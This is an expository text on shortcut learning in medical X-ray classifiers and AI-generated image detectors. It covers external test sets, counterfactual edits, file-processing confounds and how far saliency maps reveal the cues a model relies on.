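A developer who can't think of a cue to edit can still use an external test set, which for medical images usually comes from a second hospital. If accuracy falls on that set, the model may be relying on a shortcut that nobody has identified. Several teams have tested chest X-ray models this way and also inspected saliency maps, so their studies let us compare what each method contributed.

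### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. All three were DenseNet-121s, a standard design for image networks. The table gives each network's AUC, the chance that it scores a random pneumonia image above a random image without pneumonia.

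| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on held-out images from both, but 0.815 at Indiana. It also scored much lower when tested on either training hospital alone, about the same as the network trained only on that hospital. The combined test set was easier because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's, so recognising the hospital was enough to make a good guess.

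A short calculation shows how good. Suppose that a share $a$ of the pneumonia images and a share $b$ of the other images come from Mount Sinai, and that a model simply ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. It orders a random pair correctly if the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. If both come from the same hospital, the pair is a tie and counts as half:

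$$\text{AUC}=a(1-b)+\tfrac12\bigl[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\bigr]=\tfrac12+\tfrac{a-b}{2}.$$

In the combined test set, $a$ is about 0.92 and $b$ is about 0.20, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a model of this kind, which does not use the X-ray.

The researchers then trained a network to identify the hospital from the image. It was right for 99.95% of images from NIH, 99.98% from Mount Sinai and 95.6% from Indiana. To see how it did this, they divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid and calculated the evidence for each hospital in each area. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 areas were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially informative, and maps of individual images highlighted a metal token that technicians place there to mark the patient's left or right side.

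The maps highlighted one specific cue, the token, which is much like the hospital tag that Adebayo and colleagues planted. They also suggested that covering the token would not solve the problem, because most of the image identified the hospital too. Zech and colleagues say this may be due to differences in scanning, image processing or compression. But these maps explain the predictions of the network that identifies the hospital, not those of the pneumonia networks. Nobody removed the tokens from the images and reran the pneumonia networks, so the evidence that those networks used the tokens is indirect.

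The same problem can occur inside one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Zech and colleagues found the reason for the network's accuracy by looking through the images. The emergency department's machines came from a different manufacturer, and the archive stored their images with black and white reversed.

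### Changing how common pneumonia is at each hospital

A network may recognise the hospital without using it to predict pneumonia. To test whether networks do use it, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The second column below is calculated with the formula above, and the other two give the networks' measured AUCs.

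| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Internal test | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose as the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, while the Indiana score was highest in the balanced set. This is the study's best evidence of a shortcut, because the sets came from the same two hospitals and were designed to differ only in how the pneumonia cases were split between them. The Indiana scores are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. Each score has a 95% interval of about 0.09 either way, and the five intervals overlap. However, the gap between the internal and Indiana scores was statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets and close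 to zero in the balanced one.

It took several methods to identify the problem. The external test and the difference in prevalence raised suspicion, and the experiment showed that the networks used the hospital an image came from. Saliency maps highlighted the token, but someone had to look at ordinary X-rays to notice the reversed images. Anyone with a record of each image's source could also have compared the combined score with the two separate ones, without data from Indiana.

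### COVID-19 from two sources of images

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined what such detectors learn. They built Dataset I the same way, combining 112,120 negative images from NIH with 408 positive images that other researchers had collected from scientific publications and websites. In a dataset like this, any systematic difference between the sources predicts the label perfectly.

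The label and the data source match perfectly here, which is the case without exceptions that Steinmann and colleagues describe, so there is no rare group on which to measure accuracy. According to an article by the Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, correction techniques that help with weaker associations don't work in this case either.

Dataset II was meant to be a fairer collection. Its 96,270 negative images came from one hospital in Valencia, and its 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals in the same region. The same research team published both sets of images, but the sets covered different periods.

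The networks did well on held-out images from Dataset I, but the researchers report that predictive performance fell by half on Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II also did well on images from their own dataset and poorly on Dataset I, so using hospitals from one region hadn't solved the problem.

DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations before attributing the gap to shortcuts. Simpler models had the same gap. The labels also differed. Images from publications tend to show visible disease, but the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs. The researchers therefore counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained.

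### What the maps and generated images suggested

To find the cues, the researchers used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that compares the image with many real X-rays instead of one black image, so black pixels no longer automatically get an importance score of zero. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should. They also often highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows drawn on images from publications, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Readers need some knowledge of radiology to recognize that doctors don't normally look for COVID-19 in the diaphragm or the outline of the heart.

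The second method was CycleGAN, which trains two image generators. Generator $G$ turns negative X-rays into images that another network can't tell from positive ones, and generator $F$ does the reverse. A penalty for changing too much requires that a trip through both generators restore the original:

$$L_{\text{cyc}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(G(X))-X\rVert_1+\mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(F(Y))-Y\rVert_1,$$

where $X$ is a negative image and $Y$ a positive one. Unlike the pacemaker edits of Weng and colleagues, CycleGAN doesn't require anyone to name a cue, because the generators learn whatever separates the two collections.

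The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease. But they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness at the edges. These changes show which cues the data contain, since the generators learned from the images and not from the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues then ran the classifier on the edited images, and it reliably gave the images the opposite label. So the edits covered most of what the classifier used, but this test doesn't show how much it relied on the markers and how much on the lungs.

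The researchers edited X-rays by hand to test individual features. They first swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The classifier's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four raised the negative image's score by more. They had also noticed that patients' shoulders tend to be higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners raised its log odds by 6.57, multiplying the odds by about 700.

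These figures come from individual images, so they show that the classifier can respond strongly to markers and shoulders, but not how often either one determines the prediction.

Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* confirms that DeGrave and colleagues audited hundreds of models, and looked for specific shortcuts after seeing performance drop on new data. The external test revealed the problem, and the saliency maps and generated images showed which cues the models used. The team could already see from how the datasets were assembled that the source would predict the label, but they didn't know which features of the image gave the source away.

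### Why a drop doesn't prove a shortcut

A network could lose accuracy at a second hospital because the patients or the labels differ, even if it hasn't learned a shortcut. In the pneumonia study, all of Indiana's patients were outpatients, while most of Mount Sinai's images came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. Zech and colleagues also labeled a Mount Sinai image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than they used for the other two hospitals.

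The size of the drop can also be a poor guide to which network to choose for a new hospital. The network trained on both hospitals had the largest drop, from 0.931 internally to 0.815 at Indiana, but it also had the highest Indiana score of the three. The drop means that its internal score was inflated.

A British study found a drop in performance that could have several causes. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten published designs on 20,515 X-rays from 25 hospital centres. Many of the original papers had reported AUCs above 0.90. The best design, XceptionNet, had an AUC of 0.75 on held-out images, 0.78 at a separate hospital trust in Leeds and 0.71 at a hospital in Granada. It detected 65% of COVID-19 cases at Leeds and 30% at Granada.

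The labels could explain part of this. In the British data, an X-ray was positive if the patient had a positive swab within a six-week window around it, while Granada's window was 24 hours either way. The mix of cases matters too. Of Granada's 426 positive images, 76 showed no signs of COVID-19 visible to a radiologist, and XceptionNet missed 99% of these. It missed 94% of mild cases, about 70% of moderate ones and 33% of severe ones. Its 67% recall on severe cases was close to its overall recall at Leeds.

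The model may also have used the direction of the X-ray beam as a shortcut. The beam passes from back to front in a standard chest X-ray, but from front to back when the patient is too ill to be positioned for that. Front-to-back images made up 83% of the positive training images and 65% of the negative ones. Ranking images by direction alone would give an AUC of 0.59, by the same formula as for hospitals. This cue is useless at Granada, where every image is back to front. We can't tell from the fall in performance how much each of these causes contributed.

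Sometimes a classifier misses findings at a new hospital because its threshold, the score above which it reports a finding, is wrong for the new images. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images and tested them on images from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. At Stanford, one network's recall for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. Its AUC was still 0.83, so it continued to rank the images well, but the threshold the researchers had set at NIH was wrong for Stanford.

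In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia, using COVID-19 images from Germany and other pneumonia images from NIH. Its AUC was 1.00 on held-out images from these sources and 0.38 on images from new ones. Harder patients or noisy labels are a less likely explanation for this drop, because they would normally pull the AUC towards 0.5, not well below it. An AUC of 0.38 means that the network tended to rank the two diseases the wrong way round, as it would if a cue from the training data pointed to the opposite label in the new data.

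Ben Ahmed and colleagues had already cropped the images to the lungs to remove letters and arrows from the corners. When they repeated the experiment with both kinds of image from the Valencia region, the AUC was 0.96 on held-out images and 0.63 on new sources.

### Shortcuts that work at both hospitals

An external test can't expose a cue that predicts the label equally well at both hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so drains appear on many X-rays of collapsed lungs at any hospital. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier test in which a network trained on NIH images detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. Another team found the same pattern in both the NIH images and CheXpert, Stanford's public collection.

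Moving such a network from NIH to Stanford might therefore produce little or no drop in performance. Splitting the images by whether they contain a drain reveals the problem, but only if someone has thought to check for drains. The mistake matters most for patients who haven't been treated yet. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could miss a collapsed lung in the emergency department because the patient has no drain.

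In the COVID-19 study, DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam almost as well on external images as on internal ones. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both datasets, it can raise the external score. Some differences in the patients' position also carried over from one dataset to the other. The researchers conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. This is plausible, since half of that performance was lost on external data and shortcuts may account for part of the rest, but they didn't measure how much each contributed.

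The Leeds result has a similar weakness. XceptionNet did slightly better there than on held-out images from its training hospitals, but it raised more false alarms on front-to-back images. It may have learned to associate the direction of the beam with COVID-19. That association would help it in any British hospital that X-rays its sickest patients from front to back. However, these patients are more likely to have other lung diseases that resemble COVID-19, so the false alarms don't prove that the model relied on beam direction.

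Researchers can also introduce a cue into the external test set by reusing a source of training images. Ben Ahmed and colleagues list many COVID-19 studies whose negative images came from children aged one to five, while most of the COVID-19 patients were adults. A network could separate the two groups by ribcage size. It could still do so on a second test set that had new COVID-19 patients but took its negatives from the same children's collection.

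A test set with better labels may also hide a loss in performance. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, one network's average AUC rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. They think cleaner labels probably explain the rise, because groups of five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while a program had extracted NIH's from written reports. A gain of that size would have made any loss from a shortcut hard to detect.

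### Regrouping patients at one hospital

Harkness and colleagues also made two curated test splits from Leeds patients whose records showed whether they had a pneumonia other than COVID-19. They call these splits counterfactual datasets, although they didn't edit any images to make counterfactual pairs. They removed everyone with another pneumonia from the first split, and in the second they kept these patients and counted any pneumonia as positive. The suspected cue was the general appearance of pneumonia, which often accompanies COVID-19 but doesn't distinguish it from other infections.

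XceptionNet's AUC was 0.78 on all Leeds patients, 0.88 when patients with other pneumonias were excluded, and 0.75 when any pneumonia counted as positive. The rise to 0.88 suggests that other pneumonias caused many of its false alarms. The last two tests used the same negatives, patients with neither COVID-19 nor any other pneumonia, so a network that responded equally to every pneumonia should have scored about the same on both. XceptionNet's lower score when any pneumonia counted as positive means that it could distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonias to some extent.

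The researchers also report that precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, rose from 0.34 to 0.98 when other pneumonias were excluded. This increase is weak evidence about the network, because its accuracy, precision and recall together imply that about nine in ten images in that set were positive, compared with 16% of all Leeds images. A model that labelled every image "COVID-19" would have had a precision of about 0.9.

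Saliency maps of XceptionNet's correct COVID-19 predictions highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, along with wires, tubes and written annotations. Cropping the images to the lungs removed most of the annotations but not the wires and tubes. The network trained on the cropped images did slightly worse at Leeds and was worse at separating COVID-19 from other pneumonias. It misclassified 51% of patients with another pneumonia, compared with 40% for the original network. Harkness and colleagues think losing the annotations as a cue explains the lower score. They didn't test this by removing the annotations from the images given to the original network.

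### How Grad-CAM works

Many of the maps in these studies come from *Grad-CAM* (2016), a method for making a coarse saliency map from a network's last convolutional layer. This layer consists of many channels. Each one is a small grid that records how strongly some learned pattern appears in each area of the image. Grad-CAM first calculates how much each channel $k$ affects the score $z_c$ for a finding $c$, by averaging the gradient over the $H\times W$ areas of the grid. It then adds up the channels with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

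$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_k(u,v)},\qquad L_c(u,v)=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u,v)\Bigr).$$

Suppose that a network has two channels and four areas. It averages each channel over the image, then computes the score as twice the first average minus the second:

| | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
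| Channel 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 × channel 1 − channel 2 | 6 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM, up to a constant factor | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | – |

The score is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, which is also the average of the third row. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the map from a network of this design is therefore the score spread over the image, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the image. Chapagai and colleagues point out that such a map is not independent evidence about whether the score is right. Removing the negative values also leaves out areas that count against the finding, such as the lower half of this example.

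The original *Grad-CAM* paper reports that the maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one, but this doesn't show that the maps point to the right part of an X-ray. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods, and each failed at least one check. Grad-CAM's maps do depend on what the network has learned, since they changed when the researchers replaced its learned weights with random ones. But they located collapsed lungs no better than an average of the outlines that experts had drawn on other patients' X-rays.

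Arun and colleagues also trained the same design twice on the same data and compared the two models' maps. On the similarity index where 1 means identical, SmoothGrad scored 0.18 for collapsed lungs and 0.27 for pneumonia. This affects how to read Adebayo and colleagues' bone-age experiment, where SmoothGrad's maps for a clean and a shortcut model had a similarity of 0.39 on images without the tag. The two studies used different images and networks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but maps can evidently differ at least as much when neither network was deliberately given a shortcut.

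### Whether maps identify wrong predictions

Hospitals often display a heatmap next to a prediction, assuming that a doctor will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the maps contain the information a doctor would need to do this. Their two networks, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, each made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. Between 47% and 66% of the positive decisions were wrong, depending on the network and hospital.

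The researchers first checked whether the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay within the area radiologists had outlined. On 520 findings from Stanford, it did 57.5% of the time for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer. When other radiologists marked the most representative point of the same findings, their points fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

They then gave each map a score called enrichment:

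$$E=\frac{\text{share of the map's total brightness inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest occupies}}.$$

If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map's brightness, $E$ is 1.5. A map with the same brightness everywhere scores 1. The next table shows how well different scores separated the DenseNet's correct positive decisions from its wrong ones. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Confidence is the distance between the network's output and its threshold.

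| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Enrichment alone | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Change from adding enrichment to a confidence-based detector | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

The detector in the last row, fitted on NIH patients, combined confidence with a check of whether the prediction changed when the image was mirrored. Across both networks and all three locations, the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment. The measured changes were smaller than this limit.

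For the DenseNet, adding enrichment made error detection worse in Hanoi. At NIH, wrong decisions were slightly more common when maps were concentrated on the chest, so the detector counted concentration as evidence of error. In Hanoi, concentrated maps accompanied correct decisions more often. Much of this reversal probably reflects which findings the network reported at each hospital, because the relation between concentration and error was close to chance for most individual findings. Other saliency methods gave similar results on smaller samples.

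Maps that can't flag individual errors might still reveal a shortcut. If a network used the metal token on every X-ray from one hospital, its maps would be bright at the token whether its prediction was right or wrong, so they couldn't flag the errors, but someone reading a few of them might still discover the token. Enrichment would also miss any cue inside the chest, such as a drain. The study therefore gives good reason not to trust a prediction just because its heatmap looks sensible, but it doesn't measure how often maps reveal shortcuts. It also didn't have doctors read the maps, and they might notice things that a single number leaves out.

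### What a second hospital costs

External testing first requires access to another hospital's images. The Leeds images aren't public, and researchers have to apply formally to the hospital for them. Public collections make external testing much cheaper. Chapagai and colleagues had no specific funding and ran their analyses on a laptop graphics card, though they trained the transformer on a rented one. But other researchers have already trained models on the public collections, and the images' origins may be unclear, as with the COVID-19 images copied from publications.

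The labels have to mean the same thing in both places. Chapagai and colleagues could match 12 findings between NIH and Hanoi but only eight at Stanford, and they had to merge NIH's "mass" and "nodule" into one category. Mount Sinai's images came without labels, so Zech and colleagues labelled 405 written reports by hand and trained a program to label the rest. They also sorted 892 images by hand into front and side views to train a filter.

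Labels from radiologists are better but take more expert time. Five radiologists had to agree on the labels for the 3,000 Hanoi images, which means about 15,000 readings if each of them looked at every image. Rare diseases require even more work because it takes more X-rays to find enough cases. To halve the uncertainty of the Indiana scores, Zech and colleagues would have needed about four times as many pneumonia cases, or 156. Since 1% of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, they would have had to collect and label some 15,000.

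Finding the cue behind a drop in performance can take longer than training the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues' classifiers each took about five hours to train, while each CycleGAN took about a week on the same type of graphics card. Swapping the markers and rerunning the classifier took little computation, but someone first had to compare the original and generated X-rays and notice that the markers had changed.

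## A detector of AI-generated images that learned how files were processed

The COVID-19 networks that DeGrave and colleagues examined had learned from positive and negative X-rays with different origins. Detectors of AI-generated images have a similar problem, because the real photographs come from cameras and websites and the synthetic ones from a generator. Images from each source carry different traces of compression and resizing, which people usually can't see. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) showed that detectors trained on the public GenImage collection had learned to use JPEG compression and image size. A model that recognises cows doesn't need such traces. But Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) point out in *BIAS-ID* that a detector of generated images is supposed to use faint, low-level patterns, so it is also sensitive to file processing.

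In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for photographs attached to marketplace reviews. Such photographs can determine whether a customer gets a refund. The researchers collected 169,751 real review photographs and used ten generators to make 16,776 synthetic ones, each based on a real product photograph. The synthetic photographs cost about $0.038 each, or roughly $640 in total. The marketplace's hosting service had already converted the real photographs to WebP, a compressed format, while the researchers saved the synthetic ones as JPEGs.

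They took precautions against other shortcuts. For example, they discarded photographs with faces instead of blurring the faces, because blur would have appeared only in the real class. They also split the data by product, with 149,215 images for training and 37,312 for testing. Each synthetic image went in the same set as the photograph it was made from, and the program stopped with an error if any product appeared in both sets.

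The detector combined a large pretrained image encoder with 44 "forensic" features that describe fine pixel patterns. Only a small network on top of these was trained.

### A near-perfect score

The best model scored a PR-AUC of 0.9999 on the test images. PR-AUC averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.09 here, the share of synthetic images in the test set. Kuturin and colleagues knew about the earlier findings on file formats and treated the result as a warning. When they converted the synthetic test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254.

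To check that the conversion hadn't destroyed the evidence, they ran the same test on five public detectors, whose scores changed by at most 0.07. This is a weak control, because the best of the five scored only 0.300 before the conversion and two were close to random. A version of their own detector with a different encoder is a more convincing control, since its score fell by only 0.032.

They then converted the synthetic training images to WebP as well and retrained the model. It scored 0.9976 on converted test images but caught only 24.7% of the synthetic images in their original JPEG format. It gave half of those JPEGs a probability of 0.0004 or less of being synthetic.

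Kuturin and colleagues found the reason by checking a few dozen files by hand. The model labelled every file that had been through their own converter as fake, including real photographs. Only synthetic images had gone through that converter during training, so its traces had become the new shortcut. The researchers had suspected the original shortcut before testing for it, but their repair created this one. They found it by testing files with a different processing history, and they don't report using heatmaps to find either shortcut.

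The researchers next put both classes through the same final step, resizing each image to 1,200 pixels on its longer side and saving it as WebP. They also removed the forensic features. The table gives PR-AUC for all three models:

| Training data | Synthetic test images as JPEG | Synthetic test images converted to WebP |
|---|---|---|
| As collected | 0.9999 | 0.7254 |
| Synthetic images converted | 0.6732 | 0.9976 |
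| Both classes converted, no forensic features | 0.8540 | 0.9792 (real images converted too) |

The first two models appear almost perfect when tested on files processed like their training data. The JPEG test, which Kuturin and colleagues call decisive, would not have exposed the original shortcut. Its files also aren't quite like those a marketplace would receive, because customers' photographs would arrive before the hosting service had converted them.

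### What equalising the final conversion changed

The successful repair had changed two things at once, so the researchers trained every combination three times with different random starting points. These are the average scores with synthetic images as JPEGs:

| Training data | With forensic features | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Only synthetic images converted | 0.680 | 0.716 |
| Both classes converted | 0.892 | 0.857 |

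Converting both classes raised the score by 0.212 with the forensic features and 0.141 without them, or 0.176 on average. Removing the features made no difference on average. It helped slightly when only the synthetic images had been converted and hurt slightly when both classes had been, so the researchers kept the features in their final detector. The 0.141 gain without the features also suggests that the image encoder picks up processing traces by itself, although the paper describes it as nearly blind to them.

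Putting all the files through the same final step doesn't remove every trace of earlier processing. To measure what remained, Kuturin and colleagues trained a classifier on the forensic features alone, using data in which about a quarter of the images were synthetic. It scored 0.925 when only the synthetic images had been converted, 0.715 when both classes had been, and 0.593 when each file's final format was chosen at random. Guessing would score 0.254. Some of the remaining signal may be real evidence of generation, since the features are designed to detect fine pixel patterns. Adding the forensic features to the encoder's features improved the score by only 0.0009, so they contribute little to the final detector, but the encoder itself may still pick up traces of processing.

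The researchers also took 1,500 real and 1,500 synthetic test files and scored each one after eight different processing histories. Guessing would score 0.5 here:

| | Detector trained with only synthetic images converted | Final detector |
|---|---|---|
| Range of PR-AUC across the eight histories | 0.839–0.988 | 0.947–0.997 |
| PR-AUC with a random history for each file | 0.846 | 0.977 |
| Images whose predicted class changed | 59.0% | 33.0% |
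| Synthetic images whose predicted class changed | 97.5% | 59.1% |

The final detector is much steadier, but processing alone could still change its answer for more than half of the synthetic images. Loss of detail can't fully explain this, because the detector did better on JPEGs at quality 50 (0.980) than at quality 85 (0.947). Kuturin and colleagues say they measured the remaining processing cue but did not remove it.

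### Why splitting by product didn't help

Splitting the data by product prevents a model from recognising a particular jar or jacket it saw during training. But photographs of new products still go through the same hosting service, and synthetic images of them still come from the researchers' generation program, so processing predicts the label equally well on both sides of the split. Adding more products wouldn't change this.

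A split by file history needs both real and synthetic images with each of the two histories. The marketplace collection had only two of these four groups, so someone has to produce the other two.

Converting files is the easiest way to do this, but it only adds a step to their processing history. Kuturin and colleagues wrote code to save both classes as JPEGs but never ran the experiment, partly because it could have created another shortcut. JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. The new blocks would have lined up with the old ones in the synthetic images, which were already JPEGs, but the real photographs had no old blocks. Their code shifts every image by a random number of pixels to prevent this. A more thorough test would use customers' original files alongside synthetic images that had been uploaded to the marketplace and downloaded again.

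Some researchers start from uncompressed images instead. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) used Synthbuster, a collection of real and generated images in raw format, so that JPEG traces couldn't help a detector. However, Ricker and colleagues had to leave out one generator's images from that collection because they had earlier been JPEGs. They were saved as PNGs, a lossless format, so a file's current format doesn't reliably show how it was processed before.

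### Compressing both classes can hide the shortcut

Developers often test a detector by compressing real and synthetic images equally and checking its accuracy. Ricker and colleagues instead measure how the score of each image changes. If $C(x)$ is the predicted probability that image $x$ is generated, and $T(x)$ is the image after compression, the score shift is

$$\Delta_T(x)=C(T(x))-C(x).$$

They trained small detectors on 800 real and 800 generated images and averaged the shifts over several levels of JPEG compression:

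| Training data | Average shift, real images | Average shift, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes compressed at random levels | +0.077 | −0.030 |
| Only real images compressed | −0.489 | −0.571 |
| Only generated images compressed | +0.624 | +0.252 |

A detector trained on data in which only the real images had been compressed treated compression as evidence that an image was real, while one trained with only the generated images compressed learned the opposite. The two detectors had very similar results on the usual test. The score shifts also showed that none of six published detectors was completely free of bias. One of them, AIDE, became more accurate on one dataset as compression increased, even though its scores shifted towards "real".

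Ricker and colleagues call a detector biased if the average score shifts for the two classes don't cancel out. This criterion could wrongly flag a detector that never learned a compression shortcut. For example, if a detector looks for a generator's traces and answers "real" when it finds none, compression that destroys those traces would lower the scores of generated images and leave those of real images unchanged. The test also requires someone to choose the transformation, and the researchers acknowledge that their datasets may contain unknown biases.

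### Why a heatmap is hard to read here

Compression and the legitimate evidence of generation both affect the whole image, unlike the copyright tag in the horse pictures. A map that highlights a jar therefore doesn't show whether the detector responded to the jar's shape, the generator's traces or the file's compression. The saliency methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested also failed to mark a blurred background.

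Kuturin and colleagues therefore tested whether their heatmaps identified areas that mattered to the detector. They replaced the regions a map ranked highest with a blurred version, then replaced progressively more of the image. If $s$ is the detector's score and $x^{(k)}$ is the image after step $k$, the average drop is

$$D=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[s(x)-s(x^{(k)})\bigr].$$

To get a map's advantage, they subtracted the average drop for a random map from the map's own average drop. For example, an image might have four regions that contribute 3, 1, 0 and 0 points to a score of 4. Removing them in that order produces cumulative drops of 3, 4, 4 and 4, or 3.75 on average. Removing them in a random order, such as 0, 1, 3, 0, produces drops of 0, 1, 4 and 4, or 2.25 on average. The first map's advantage is then 1.5. But if each region contributes 1 point, every order produces drops of 1, 2,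 3 and 4, so every map's advantage is zero even though the detector uses the whole image.

The random map was one of three controls that did not depend on the detector. Of the other two, one highlighted the centre of the image and the other its edges. The researchers resampled the images 2,000 times and recalculated the average advantage each time to get a 95% interval. A method passed if the whole interval was above zero.

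The main comparison used the final detector, 60 fully synthetic images and 200 real photographs in which an AI tool had changed one area. Occlusion blurs one patch at a time, and RISE hides random sets of patches. Attention rollout follows the weights that a transformer gives to different parts of its input. The region ensemble combines three maps based on groups of similar neighbouring pixels. The last column shows a score for how well each map matches the edited area, where 1 is a perfect match.

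| Map | Advantage, edited photographs | Advantage, synthetic images | Match with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | 0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) | – |
| Occlusion | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | 0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) | 0.360 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 (0.124 to 0.193) | 0.059 (0.026 to 0.089) | 0.466 |
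| Integrated gradients | 0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | 0.069 (0.048 to 0.092) | 0.180 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) | 0.112 |
| Centre control | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) | 0.462 |
| Edge control | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) | 0.380 |

RISE has no entry in the last column because only five of its maps contained any positive evidence. Of the 15 methods tested, twelve passed on edited photographs and eight on synthetic images, far more than chance would produce. Neither the centre nor the edge control passed, but the centre control matched the edited areas about as well as the region ensemble did, because edits tend to be near the middle. A heatmap can therefore land on the edit and look convincing without containing any information about the detector.

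The results also depend on the detector. When the detector was trained with only the synthetic images converted, no method beat the random map on edited photographs. That detector classified 96 of the 100 edited photographs as real, so the methods had little positive evidence to locate.

### When two replacements disagree

Like SPIRE's grey boxes, the blur itself may affect the prediction. It also favours occlusion maps, which are made by blurring. Filling the area with a diffusion model would look more natural, but it would add the traces the detector looks for.

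The researchers repeated part of the test using an average colour instead of blur. They did this only for the detector trained with one class converted. The table gives the advantage over a random map on edited photographs, where "single regions" and "compact region" are two of the maps in the ensemble:

| Map | Blur, 368 photographs | Average colour, 120 of them |
|---|---|---|
| Single regions | −0.755 (−2.590 to 0.423) | 2.359 (−0.154 to 6.561) |
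| Compact region | −1.055 (−3.733 to 0.674) | 0.781 (−0.30 to 2.27) |
| Region ensemble | −0.835 (−2.932 to 0.566) | 1.798 (−0.464 to 5.421) |

All three averages changed sign, but every interval includes zero, so the change isn't good evidence that the maps work with one replacement and fail with the other. A few photographs dominate the averages. With the average colour as the replacement, the single-region map beat the random map on only 53 of 120 photographs, despite its large positive average.

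Other studies also suggest repeating the test with a second replacement. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which used breast MRI scans, the order of the two best methods depended on how the researchers replaced the removed areas. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that rankings agreed better across versions of the test when the removed pixels were filled in by noisy interpolation instead of with a fixed value.

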